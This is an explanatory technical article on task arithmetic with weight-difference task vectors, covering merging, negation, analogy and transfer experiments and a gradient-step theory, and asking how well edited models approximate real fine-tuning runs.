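# Task arithmetic with task vectors, and how well edited models approximate real fine-tuning

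## Task vectors and three meanings of approximating a fine-tuning run

Task arithmetic changes a neural network's behaviour by adding and subtracting weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. A researcher trains a network further on some task, then subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get a difference called a task vector. Adding the task vector to a network, subtracting it, or combining it with task vectors from other tasks gives a new network without any more training. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique for image classifiers and language models, and it has become a common method of merging, which means combining several trained models into one.

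Researchers have since used these edited models as substitutes for training that nobody ran, or whose records nobody released. Whether this works depends on what the edited model is supposed to reproduce: the final model, the path training took to reach it, or the knowledge the network gained and lost.

### Training in brief

Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones on some set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent lowers the loss by subtracting from each weight its gradient entry multiplied by a small number called the learning rate.

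A toy model has two weights, (1.0, 2.0). If the gradient there is (−4, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the update subtracts 0.1 × (−4, 1) from the weights, which become (1.4, 1.9).

Real training repeats this step many times, usually computing each gradient on a small batch of examples. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. For instance, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 updates (Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*). If a single batch holds the whole training set, an epoch is one update. Hardly anyone trains large models that way, but the case is convenient for theory.

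Developers usually train large models in two stages. Pre-training on broad data produces a base model, and fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The fine-tuning trajectory is the sequence of weights the model passes through during fine-tuning, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point on it. Most developers who release a fine-tuned model publish the final weights and perhaps the base model, but not the checkpoints in between.

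### The task vector and the edit

Write θ_base for the weights before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights after it. The task vector τ is the difference, taken weight by weight:

τ = θ_ft − θ_base

An edit adds a multiple of τ to a model's weights:

new weights = base weights + λτ

The number λ is the scaling coefficient. At λ = 0 the edit leaves the pretrained model unchanged, and at λ = 1 it gives the fine-tuned model. Values in between give models whose weights lie on the straight line between those two.

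Suppose the toy model's update from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.4, 1.9) was a very short fine-tuning run on labelled Amazon reviews, which taught the model to tell favourable from unfavourable reviews. The run's task vector is (0.4, −0.1). A separate run from the same base teaches the model to sort news by topic. It ends at (0.9, 2.6), so its task vector is (−0.1, 0.6).

*Addition* is meant to produce one model that can do both tasks. The two vectors sum to (0.3, 0.5), so at λ = 1 the edited model has the weights (1.3, 2.5). At λ = 0.5 it has (1.15, 2.25), which is the average of the two fine-tuned models. Ilharco and colleagues point out that λ = 0.5 gives this average for any two task vectors from the same base.

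*Negation* aims to make the model worse at a task or less prone to some behaviour. Subtracting the review vector at λ = 1 gives (0.6, 2.1). This point lies on the straight line from the fine-tuned model through the base, the same distance beyond the base.

*Analogy* estimates a task vector when suitable data is missing. Suppose a researcher wants a classifier for Yelp reviews but has labels only for Amazon ones. She can fine-tune on unlabeled text from each site to get two more vectors, say (0.2, 0.2) for Amazon text and (0.1, 0.5) for Yelp text. Subtracting the first from the second gives (−0.1, 0.3), which represents the change from Amazon to Yelp. Adding this to the Amazon classification vector gives (0.3, 0.2) as an estimate of the Yelp classification vector, and the edited model has the weights (1.3, 2.2).

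Task arithmetic works entry by entry, so the models must share an architecture. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) sets a stricter condition, defining each of the three operations only when all the vectors come from the same base model. Without a common base, there is no reason to expect the 500th weight of one network to have the same function as the 500th weight of another.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes addition, negation and scaling as editing that needs no access to training data, which is true of the original training set. But Ilharco and colleagues still use held-out examples to choose λ, testing a range of values on them. The edited model in a published result is therefore usually the best of several candidates, and another λ might have performed noticeably worse.

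The toy model can also show why the outcome of an edit is hard to predict. Suppose that for one particular input its output is the product of its two weights. The base model then outputs 2.0, the review model 2.66 and the news model 2.34. Adding both changes in output to the base output would give 3.0, but the model with both vectors outputs 3.25. Subtracting a vector doesn't exactly reverse the effect of adding it either. Fine-tuning on reviews raised this output by 0.66, while subtracting the review vector lowers it by 0.74. Real networks multiply weights together through many layers, so even exact arithmetic on the weights gives, at best, approximate control over behaviour.

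### Another vector with the same name

The term "task vector" has another meaning in research on in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that the effect of those examples can often be captured by a single vector of activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trace the usage for weights to Ilharco and colleagues and the usage for activations to Hendel and colleagues.

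*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure. A prompt lists pairs of words, each pair joined by an arrow. The experimenter copies the activations at the last arrow and inserts them at the arrow of a bare prompt such as "big →", and the model performs the task without any examples in that prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar vector from the average outputs of a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. When the prompt held no examples, adding this vector to the activations of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, raised accuracy on six simple tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

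These interventions affect the model only while they are applied and leave its weights unchanged. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a mathematical correspondence between fine-tuning weights and training changes to activations, so the two kinds of vector are related. But a vector extracted from a prompt doesn't come from a fine-tuning run, so it has no run to approximate. From here on, "task vector" means a difference between weights.

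### What the subtraction leaves out

A task vector depends only on where a run started and where it ended. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate η, each step adds −η times the current gradient to the weights, so the steps add up to

τ = −η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)

where g₁ to g_K are the gradients at the K steps. A sum is the same in whatever order its terms come, and steps that cancel each other leave no trace in it.

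Another run of the toy model could go from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.0, 1.5), then to (1.7, 1.6), then to (1.4, 1.9). Its task vector would be (0.4, −0.1), the same as that of the run that got there in one step. The point halfway along this vector is (1.2, 1.95), but neither run ever had those weights. Two real runs will almost never end on exactly the same weights, but the example shows that a run's route cannot be calculated from τ and the base model alone. Any intermediate models calculated from these two depend on an assumption about the route, usually that it was straight.

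*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that every merging method takes one point per task, from a final checkpoint, although a run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) produces a whole trajectory of points that could be used instead. Ignoring the rest of the trajectory seems at first to matter little for merging, since the aim is a good final model, but it matters more to anyone who wants to study the run itself.

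### Result, path and knowledge

The literature contains at least three different claims that task arithmetic approximates fine-tuning. They are easy to confuse because the same formula produces the edited models in each case.

The **result claim** is that an edited model matches a model trained for the same purpose. For addition, the natural comparison is joint training, in which one model learns several tasks by minimising the sum of their losses. Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues (2025) defend this form of the claim in *On Task Vectors and Gradients*. They describe task arithmetic as an approximation of joint training and derive how far the edited weights are from the jointly trained ones. For analogy, the comparison would be a model fine-tuned on the target task. For negation, the comparison is less obvious, but it might be a model trained without the unwanted data.

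To test the result claim, we have to train the comparison model from the same base and on the same data, then compare it with the edited model. Equal weights would confirm the claim, since they guarantee equal outputs on every input. If the weights differ, we have to compare outputs, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Accuracy is a rather blunt measure for this, since two models can both score 90% and fail on entirely different examples. The choice of comparison model also matters. The 2022 finding that adding two vectors preserved, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models is good evidence that addition is useful, but weaker evidence about joint training, because the comparison included no jointly trained model.

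The **path claim** is that edited models at intermediate values of λ match the real checkpoints that a run passed through. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, wanted to find out what data a model had learned from, with access only to its base and final weights. They replaced the missing intermediate checkpoints with "synthetic checkpoints" at regular intervals on the straight line between the two. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, use similar points for a related purpose and call them pseudo-checkpoints. Each one is (1 − α) times the base weights plus α times the fine-tuned weights, which equals base weights + ατ, so α is the scaling coefficient λ. They treat α as a measure of training progress, with values near 0 representing an early stage of the run and values near 1 a late one.

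Testing that requires a run with saved checkpoints. For each checkpoint, one can measure the distance to the nearest point on the line, relative to the length of τ, and compare the two models' losses, gradients and predictions on the same examples. The timing also needs checking, because the closest match to the checkpoint halfway through training may be at λ = 0.9.

A method's success with pseudo-checkpoints does not replace this test. Huang and colleagues estimated a model's training mixture more accurately, on average, with linearly interpolated checkpoints than with the real ones. If the interpolated checkpoints were useful because they resembled the real ones, we would expect the real ones to work at least as well. The result shows that interpolated checkpoints are useful for this purpose, but it gives little reason to think they are faithful to the real ones.

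The **knowledge claim** is that the behaviour of an edited model shows what fine-tuning taught or erased. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies on this claim when it subtracts a fine-tuning change from a parent model's initial weights and treats the resulting "evolution model" as containing the knowledge that changed. The claim is attractive because nobody can read the long list of numbers in a task vector, but anyone can put questions to a model and examine its answers.

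A fair test of the knowledge claim needs an independent record of what fine-tuning changed. Experimenters could fine-tune on invented facts, so that they know what the model had to learn, and record which questions the base model answered correctly but the fine-tuned model does not. If the knowledge claim is right, the edited model's answers will change on those items and not on others. New answers where the base and fine-tuned models agree would count against the claim, because the arithmetic would have caused a change that fine-tuning did not. The toy model's lopsided response to negation shows how this could happen.

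Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the others. A single task vector at λ = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, even if the training path was nothing like the straight line from the pretrained weights to the fine-tuned ones. Two runs could each follow a straight line, with every pseudo-checkpoint correct, and their vectors could still interfere badly when added. A merged model might match a jointly trained one in average accuracy but lack particular facts that joint training would have kept. If a model learns something in its first epoch and loses it by the last, comparing the two endpoints could miss it, even if the comparison accurately describes the net change.

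## Editing experiments: combining, removing and transferring what fine-tuning taught

Most experiments on task arithmetic report an edited model's test score. How much we can learn from that score about how well the edited model approximates real fine-tuning depends on the comparison model. Some researchers compare the edited model with the unedited base, others with models fine-tuned on one task each, and only a few with the model that real training would have produced.

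### Adding tasks together

Ilharco and colleagues ran many of their 2022 experiments on CLIP, a family of models that classify an image by matching it to short text descriptions of the possible classes. Because the classes are given as text, a CLIP model can attempt a new classification task without training on it. They fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP separately on each of eight tasks: car models, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and two collections of satellite images. Each run took 2,000 updates on batches of 128 images.

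The merging experiments scaled the sum of the task vectors by a single λ, chosen from 21 values between 0 and 1. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, but the best value varied considerably between combinations of tasks.

Some of the tasks are much harder than others, so the paper reports each of the merged model's accuracies as a share of what the corresponding single-task model achieved. On this scale, pairs of vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best model merged from all eight vectors averaged 91.2%. An appendix reports that one model trained jointly on all eight tasks averaged 99.4%, so adding the vectors fell about eight points short of joint training. The loss from addition grew with the number of tasks, so good results with pairs are a poor guide to larger merges.

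A merged pair may be closer to an ensemble than to a jointly trained model. An ensemble runs both fine-tuned models on the same input and averages their outputs. At λ = 0.5, the accuracy of merged pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the corresponding ensembles, which were slightly more accurate on average.

The authors also merged models that other people had fine-tuned. They downloaded six versions of T5, a text model from Google, trained for tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. Merged pairs kept 96.7% of the separate models' performance on average, but the results varied more than they had for the image models. Learning rates may explain some of the variation. In the image experiments, raising the learning rate hurt merged models sooner than it hurt individual ones, and people who release fine-tuned models rarely choose a learning rate with merging in mind.

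Another experiment tested whether adding a task vector from someone else's model could improve a model on its own task. For each of four T5 classifiers, the authors searched 427 public models for the best vector to add. The average score rose only slightly, from 78.1 to 78.6.

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* repeated the experiment of adding pairs of task vectors in 2026 on four large CLIP-type models, with the strength fixed in advance. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Merging raised accuracy on the two tasks from about 58% to about 79%, and accuracy on an unrelated set of images rose slightly. Models fine-tuned on one task averaged about 91%, so these merges fell further short of fine-tuning than the 2022 merges did. Part of the difference is probably because each vector was added at only a quarter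 of its full strength.

### Merging public language models

Image classifiers are a limited guide to language models, which people fine-tune for much broader purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, tested merging on four models with three to eight billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 series. For each model, they collected 12 public fine-tuned versions and merged 15 random subsets at each of several sizes from two to ten, as well as the full set of 12. They scored every merged model on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

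They compared six merging methods, and task arithmetic, the oldest, was the most reliable. Merges of two models beat the starting model in only 49% of cases, merges of four did so in 88%, and merges of six or more always did. The gains were small, reaching an average of 1.0 percentage point with all 12 models, but they are striking because three quarters of the individual fine-tuned models scored below their starting model.

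The two Llama starting models were the Instruct versions, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the study is more about editing finished assistants than raw pre-trained models. It is also somewhat unclear how strong the edit was. Hitit and colleagues give a formula that sums the task vectors at λ = 1, but in their discussion they describe the method as effectively averaging them. An average would fit their finding that the merged weights stayed close to the starting point.

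Their comparison with the best individual version is harder to trust. They report that merging all 12 versions beat it for three of the four starting models, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. But in the same results, nine of the 12 individual versions of the smaller Qwen3 model score higher than the one they treat as the best.

These benchmarks do not test what many of the models were built to do. The 12 versions of one Llama model included a home assistant and an evaluator of offers from the television show *Shark Tank*. A merged model could gain a point on general knowledge and lose those skills completely. The study is evidence that merging can be useful, but it included no jointly trained models, so it provides little evidence about whether merging matches joint training.

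One of the other five methods, TIES-Merging, appears often in later work. Yadav and colleagues designed it in 2023 to deal with sign conflicts, where one task vector raises a weight and another lowers it. It has three steps:

1. Within each task vector, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, find the direction that prevails across the vectors, and set to zero any change in the opposite direction.
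3. Average what remains and add it to the base.

Suppose three runs change the same weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1, and all three changes survive the first step. The prevailing direction is up, so TIES drops the −0.1. The version that Hitit and colleagues describe still divides the remaining sum of 0.6 by three, which raises the weight by 0.2. A plain average would raise it by about 0.17.

When they merged all 12 models with TIES, the result scored 4.3 points below the starting model on average, and 8.3 points below for the larger Llama model. They had set TIES to keep only the largest 10% of changes. When they kept nearly all of them, accuracy recovered and the method behaved almost like plain task arithmetic. This suggests that the trimming caused most of the loss and the sign rule caused little of it.

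Two methods that rework the main directions of each weight matrix also lost accuracy, by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues think the failing methods moved the weights too far from the starting model, and their distance measurements fit this explanation. These more elaborate methods had done well on image models, but that success did not carry over.

### Subtracting a task

For negation, Ilharco and colleagues chose λ differently, taking the largest value at which the model kept at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that served as a control. A small loss on ImageNet is therefore expected, and the main finding is how far accuracy on the target task falls within that limit.

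On the largest CLIP model, negation, or subtracting a task's vector from the model's weights, cut average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Random vectors of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but only reduced accuracy on the tasks to 60.9%. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the task, cut task accuracy to 3.9% but also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. However, an appendix reports that moving the base model's weights only partway toward those of the gradient-ascent model gave a better trade-off than negation did.

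Negating the task vector for handwritten digits cut accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7%, below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten digits. The edit seems to have steered the model away from the right answers rather than just removing its ability to recognize digits. If the aim is to approximate a model that never learned the task, this edit went too far.

Testing on a single control task can also miss damage. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* tested negation at λ = 1 with two controls, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a set of small images in 100 everyday categories). Accuracy on the task being removed fell by 30.1 points. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 points on ImageNet but by 13.4 on CIFAR-100. Halving λ reduced the CIFAR-100 drop to 4.2 points, while accuracy on the removed task still fell by 22.0.

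Fine-tuning the same four models on the same tasks lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 7.1 points on average, and negation lowered it by almost twice as much. Negation should have raised accuracy if subtracting a vector simply reversed the effect of adding it. The toy model showed a mild form of this asymmetry, but here the asymmetry is large enough to matter in practice.

Ilharco and colleagues also used negation to make a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, on highly toxic online comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. A classifier flagged 4.8% of 1,000 texts generated before the edit as toxic, and 0.8% of 1,000 generated after it. They tracked fluency by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, and chose the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its original value. Perplexity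 rose from 16.4 to 16.9.

In the same experiment, actually fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on harmless comments for the same purpose left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2, so the edited model was better on both measures. But the advantage of editing may depend on model size, since negation on GPT-2 Small only reduced toxic texts from 3.7% to 2.5%.

Negation worked best on tasks where fine-tuning had brought large gains. It was less effective at making CLIP forget celebrities' faces, and the authors suggest that this is because fine-tuning on those faces had barely improved accuracy. They conclude that if a model already shows an unwanted behaviour strongly, fine-tuning adds little, and the resulting vector is poorly suited to removing the behaviour.

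### Analogies and the missing control

The example of Amazon and Yelp reviews comes from an experiment by Ilharco and colleagues, who used three sizes of T5 to classify reviews from each site with labels from the other. With the medium-sized model and Yelp as the target, a model fine-tuned on Amazon labels scored 92.3%, the analogy scored 93.0%, and a model fine-tuned on Yelp labels scored 93.4%. The analogy beat the model fine-tuned on the other site's labels in all six combinations of model size and target. On average, it closed a little over half the gap between that model and one fine-tuned on the target site's labels.

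This is a fair test of the result claim because it includes the model that the analogy is meant to replace. But the way λ was chosen made some of the improvement hard to avoid. The authors scaled the classification vector and the difference between the two text vectors separately, trying 11 values for each. One of the 121 combinations gives the classification vector full weight and the text vectors none, which is the model fine-tuned on the other site's labels. The selected analogy therefore could not do worse than that model on the examples used to choose λ.

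They also tried analogies on images. To improve recognition of lion sketches, for instance, one can add the vectors for dog sketches and lion photographs, then subtract the vector for dog photographs. Across four such target groups and three CLIP models, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points, about as much as 100 labelled examples would have added. However, they compared the edited models only with unedited ones. Fine-tuning on dog sketches might by itself help a model recognise lion sketches, in which case the other two vectors would be unnecessary.

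*Platonic Task Arithmetic* includes the control that was missing. It takes images from DomainNet, a dataset with the same 345 classes in several visual styles. One set of analogies combines two arbitrary halves of the classes with photographs and sketches. Another combines natural and manufactured things with photographs and paintings, which should suit the method better because the two groups of classes really differ. Each set has four tasks, and holding out each task in turn on six models gives 24 trials. These are the average accuracies on the held-out task for edits made directly to the weights:

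| Model | Arbitrary halves; photographs and sketches | Natural and manufactured; photographs and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.99% | 87.88% |
| Better of the two positive vectors, used alone | 90.94% | 88.79% |
| Both positive vectors, nothing subtracted | 91.05% | 88.88% |
| Full analogy | 90.90% | 88.61% |
| Fine-tuned on the held-out task | 92.17% | 90.76% |

The full analogy beat the unedited model by 0.91 and 0.73 points, consistent with the 2022 findings. One vector alone gave nearly all of that gain. The combination did best without the subtraction, but even then it beat the better positive vector by only 0.11 ± 0.33 points in one set and 0.09 ± 0.42 in the other. A single accuracy figure in these trials has a standard error of 0.87 points, so margins this small mean very little. With the subtraction, the analogy fell slightly behind the single vector, by 0.04 and 0.18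 points.

The control is a little harsh on the analogy, because picking the better of two noisy scores in each trial favours the single vector. Real fine-tuning was also only two to three points above the unedited model, which left the analogy little room to show an improvement. But doubling the strength of the edit brought accuracy below that of the unedited model. The review experiments are less exposed to this criticism because they included a comparison of the analogy with its classification vector alone. For the picture analogies, the gain over the unedited model is no longer good evidence that the analogy itself had any effect.

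### Moving an update to another base model

When a developer releases a new base model, anyone who fine-tuned the old one would normally have to repeat the work. With task arithmetic, they can instead subtract the old base's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and add the difference to the new base, without fine-tuning it. This relaxes the rule that all task vectors must share a base, and it assumes that the old and new bases are similar enough for their weights to correspond.

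The chat vector was an early version of this idea. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's LLaMA-2 further on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between LLaMA-2-chat and the original LLaMA-2. GPT-4 graded the edited model's answers to 80 questions and gave them an average of 7.03 out of 10. The same Chinese model scored 6.13 after ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 prompts and replies. With a different Chinese model, fine-tuning did better, scoring 7.58 against 7.07 for the chat vector.

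Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, applied the method to successive versions of the same model. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base from Llama 3.0 Instruct, both with eight billion weights, and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base at full strength. They then compared the edited model with the real Llama 3.1 Instruct:

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 base | Edited model | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Llama 3.0 Instruct |
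|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 76.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 81.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 | 28.8 |

The rise on IFEval is remarkable for an edit that took no training, and it put the edited model above the one that was actually fine-tuned. But on competition maths, the edited model was 20 points behind. On every benchmark except IFEval, it scored within 1.3 points of Llama 3.0 Instruct, the model that supplied the update (last column). This suggests a different reading from that of Lin and colleagues, who emphasise how often edited models perform comparably to their fine-tuned counterparts.

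The reverse experiment fits this interpretation. Adding the Llama 3.1 update to the Llama 3.0 base raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7, much closer to Llama 3.1 Instruct's score than to Llama 3.0 Instruct's. The two base models started with similar scores, so the edited model's abilities depended mostly on which update it received.

The edit should approximate the Llama 3.1 base after the fine-tuning that Meta gave Llama 3.0, so Llama 3.1 Instruct is not quite the right comparison. A model trained that way might well score close to the edited model, but none was available to test.

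In a multilingual experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, with about 15,000 examples for each language, and added each weight update to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On a translated version of MMLU, Turkish accuracy rose from 27.7% to 43.2% and Malagasy from 27.6% to 32.3%. Sinhala accuracy fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, but Llama 3.1 Instruct had already outscored the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model in that language before the edit. Guessing gives about 25% on these four-option questions, so only the Turkish result is far above chance. Lin and colleagues also did not fine-tune Llama 3.1 Instruct on the same examples, so the results don't show how much of the benefit of real training the edit captured.

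Their experiment with OLMo 2 does have the right comparison. OLMo 2 is an open language model with public checkpoints from its pre-training. The authors took five, three from a long first stage on general web text and two from a short second stage on higher-quality and more technical material. They fine-tuned each one on the same 220,000 maths examples, then added each resulting update to the other four checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the updates numbered by the checkpoint they came from:

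| Starting checkpoint | Unedited | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 | Real fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stage one, 300,000 steps) | 13.2 | – | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 45.1 |
| 2 (stage one, 600,000 steps) | 19.4 | 26.6 | – | 25.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 50.7 |
| 3 (stage one, 929,000 steps) | 24.4 | 32.0 | 39.8 | – | 22.6 | 24.0 | 60.4 |
| 4 (stage two, 6,000 steps) | 64.5 | 27.5 | 25.9 | 68.6 | – | 72.9 | 75.7 |
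| 5 (stage two, 12,000 steps) | 65.5 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 70.3 | 77.1 | – | 75.5 |

Transfer between the two late checkpoints came close to real fine-tuning. Update 4 brought checkpoint 5 to 77.1%, compared with 75.5% from its own fine-tuning, though a difference of that size could be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. Among the three early checkpoints, transfer raised scores but left them at least 20 points below real fine-tuning. Some transfers between early and late checkpoints sharply lowered scores. For example, update 1 took checkpoint 5 from 65.5% to 19.6%.

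Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that only a fairly capable model can use an update from another model. The other is that transfer works between models that are close together and linearly connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Closeness can't be the full explanation, because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in both directions, yet update 3 improved checkpoint 4 while update 4 made checkpoint 3 slightly worse. Lin and colleagues infer the linear connection from the pattern of scores, so it remains a hypothesis about why transfer fails.

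A failed edit can still be a good starting point for training. After fine-tuning, the damaged combination of checkpoint 5 and update 1 reached 78.6%, three points above checkpoint 5 with ordinary fine-tuning. The edit had apparently destroyed little that training couldn't quickly restore, but it doesn't replace fine-tuning if the model still has to be fine-tuned afterwards.

### What the scores can test

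The evidence that edited models perform as well as trained ones is mixed. They can score within a few points of trained models when few tasks are merged or when an update is transferred between closely related base models. But merging eight image tasks left a gap of eight points with joint training, and transferring an update between models at different pre-training stages made the receiving model worse. None of the merged large language models was compared with a jointly trained one, so it is still uncertain how far the image result applies to them.

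The edited Llama beat Llama 3.1 Instruct on IFEval, and negation beat fine-tuning on harmless comments. Both results would please a developer, but for someone who wants to know what real training would have produced, scoring above the trained model is also an error.

Benchmark scores can't test the path claim, because they measure what a model can do, not which weights a training run passed through. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues saved checkpoints while fine-tuning models on handwritten digits and satellite images, made a task vector from each checkpoint, and added the vectors from the two runs. The merged model's accuracy levelled off with checkpoints from a few hundred updates into the 2,000-update runs, which fits the theory that links short fine-tuning runs to gradient steps. Merged models built from early and late checkpoints could therefore score about the same, so their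 scores would not be enough to tell which part of the run they came from.

They also compared the directions of the vectors and found that the early ones soon pointed almost the same way as the final one. This is evidence about the path of fine-tuning because it comes from the weights of real checkpoints. But direction describes only part of the path, since two checkpoints can lie in the same direction from the base model at very different distances.

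## Theory: when a task vector equals a gradient step

When each fine-tuning run consists of a single update, adding the task vectors gives exactly the weights that joint training would give. Zhou and colleagues built a theory around this case to explain why task arithmetic works and why vectors from short runs merge well. They then work out how the edited model diverges from the jointly trained one as the runs get longer.

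### One step

Suppose there are T tasks. Write g_i for the gradient of task i's average loss at the base weights, and G for the sum g₁ + … + g_T. One epoch of full-batch gradient descent makes a single update, so the task vector is

τ_i = −ηg_i

Adding all T vectors with scaling coefficient λ gives

edited weights = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + … + τ_T) = θ_base − ληG

The gradient of the summed losses is the sum of the gradients, so one joint step with learning rate λη also ends at θ_base − ληG, which completes the proof. Here λ sets the size of the joint step, a meaning it lacks in the editing experiments.

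The toy model from earlier illustrates this. Its review vector, (0.4, −0.1), came from one step with learning rate 0.1 and gradient (−4, 1). If the news vector, (−0.1, 0.6), also came from one step at that learning rate, its gradient was (1, −6). The two gradients sum to (−3, −5), so a joint step at the same rate takes the model from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.3, 2.5), which is also the result of adding both task vectors.

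The match depends on how we define joint training. Zhou and colleagues add up the tasks' average losses, so a task with 1,000 examples counts as much as one with 100,000. Pooling and shuffling the two datasets would give the larger one far more influence, and even the first step would differ from the edit.

### The second step

On the second step, each single-task run computes its gradient at weights the other tasks have not affected, while joint training computes every task's gradient at the same shared weights. The size of the resulting gap depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how the gradient changes as the weights move. If H_i is task i's Hessian at the base weights, a small move d changes that task's gradient from g_i to about g_i + H_i d.

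Two steps on task i alone therefore end at about

θ_base − 2ηg_i + η²H_i g_i

Scaling and adding the T task vectors gives

edited weights ≈ θ_base − 2ληG + λη² Σ_i H_i g_i

while two joint steps at learning rate λη give

joint weights ≈ θ_base − 2ληG + λ²η² Σ_i H_i G

The terms in η are identical, so subtracting leaves

edited − joint = −λη² Σ_i H_i(λG − g_i) + terms in η³ and higher powers

The gap is large when a task's loss curves sharply and its own gradient differs from the scaled joint gradient.

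For two epochs, Zhou and colleagues' printed theorem gives the gap as +η² Σ_i H_i(λG − g_i), omitting the minus sign and the λ in front. The last line of the proof in their appendix has both, so they seem to have made the error when writing up the theorem. (The appendix also has a stray ½ in the expansion for the second epoch, which disappears a few lines later.) *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the co-authors, repeats the printed statement. The main conclusion still holds because the gap is still proportional to η², but anyone who used the printed formula to correct an edited model would adjust it in the wrong direction.

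An example with a single weight θ makes this easy to check. Task A has the loss ½(θ − 2)² and task B has the loss 2(θ + 1)², so A's best weight is 2 and B's is −1. Start at 0 with learning rate 0.1 and λ = 0.5:

| | Task A alone | Task B alone | Edited model | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| After two steps | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.13 | −0.175 |
| At convergence | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

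After two steps the gap is +0.045, which is what the derived formula gives. The printed one gives −0.09.

The last row shows how much the two methods can differ. Task B's loss has four times the curvature of task A's, so it rises much more for the same distance from its optimum. Joint training accounts for this and settles nearer to B's optimum. Averaging the converged models ignores it, and the resulting edited model lies on the other side of the base. The edited model has a combined loss of 5.6, compared with 3.6 for the jointly trained model and 4.0 for the base, which has had no fine-tuning.

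Crisostomi attributes the divergence to loss surfaces that curve differently from task to task. This is right for plain averaging (λ = 1/T), where the second-order gap vanishes if all the Hessians are equal. At other values of λ, a gap can remain even with only one task.

### Three models halfway through a run

For a single weight θ with loss ½θ², the gradient is θ and the Hessian is 1. Fine-tuning from θ = 1 with learning rate 0.1 moves the weight to 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two, so the task vector after two steps is −0.19.

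There are at least three reasonable ways to get a model halfway through this run. One can add half the task vector, repeat the run at half the learning rate, or save the checkpoint after half the steps. Each gives a different weight, and the differences grow with the length of the run:

| Model | Run of 2 steps | Run of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Half the task vector | 0.905 | 0.561 |
| Same number of steps at half the learning rate | 0.9025 | 0.358 |
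| Real checkpoint after half the steps | 0.9 | 0.349 |
| End of the full run | 0.81 | 0.122 |

In the short training run, all three models are within 0.005 of each other, so the choice between them hardly matters. In the long training run, the model made with half the task vector is much less trained than the other two. The real run covers most of the distance early, while the gradient is large, so halfway through it the model is about 74% of the way along the vector.

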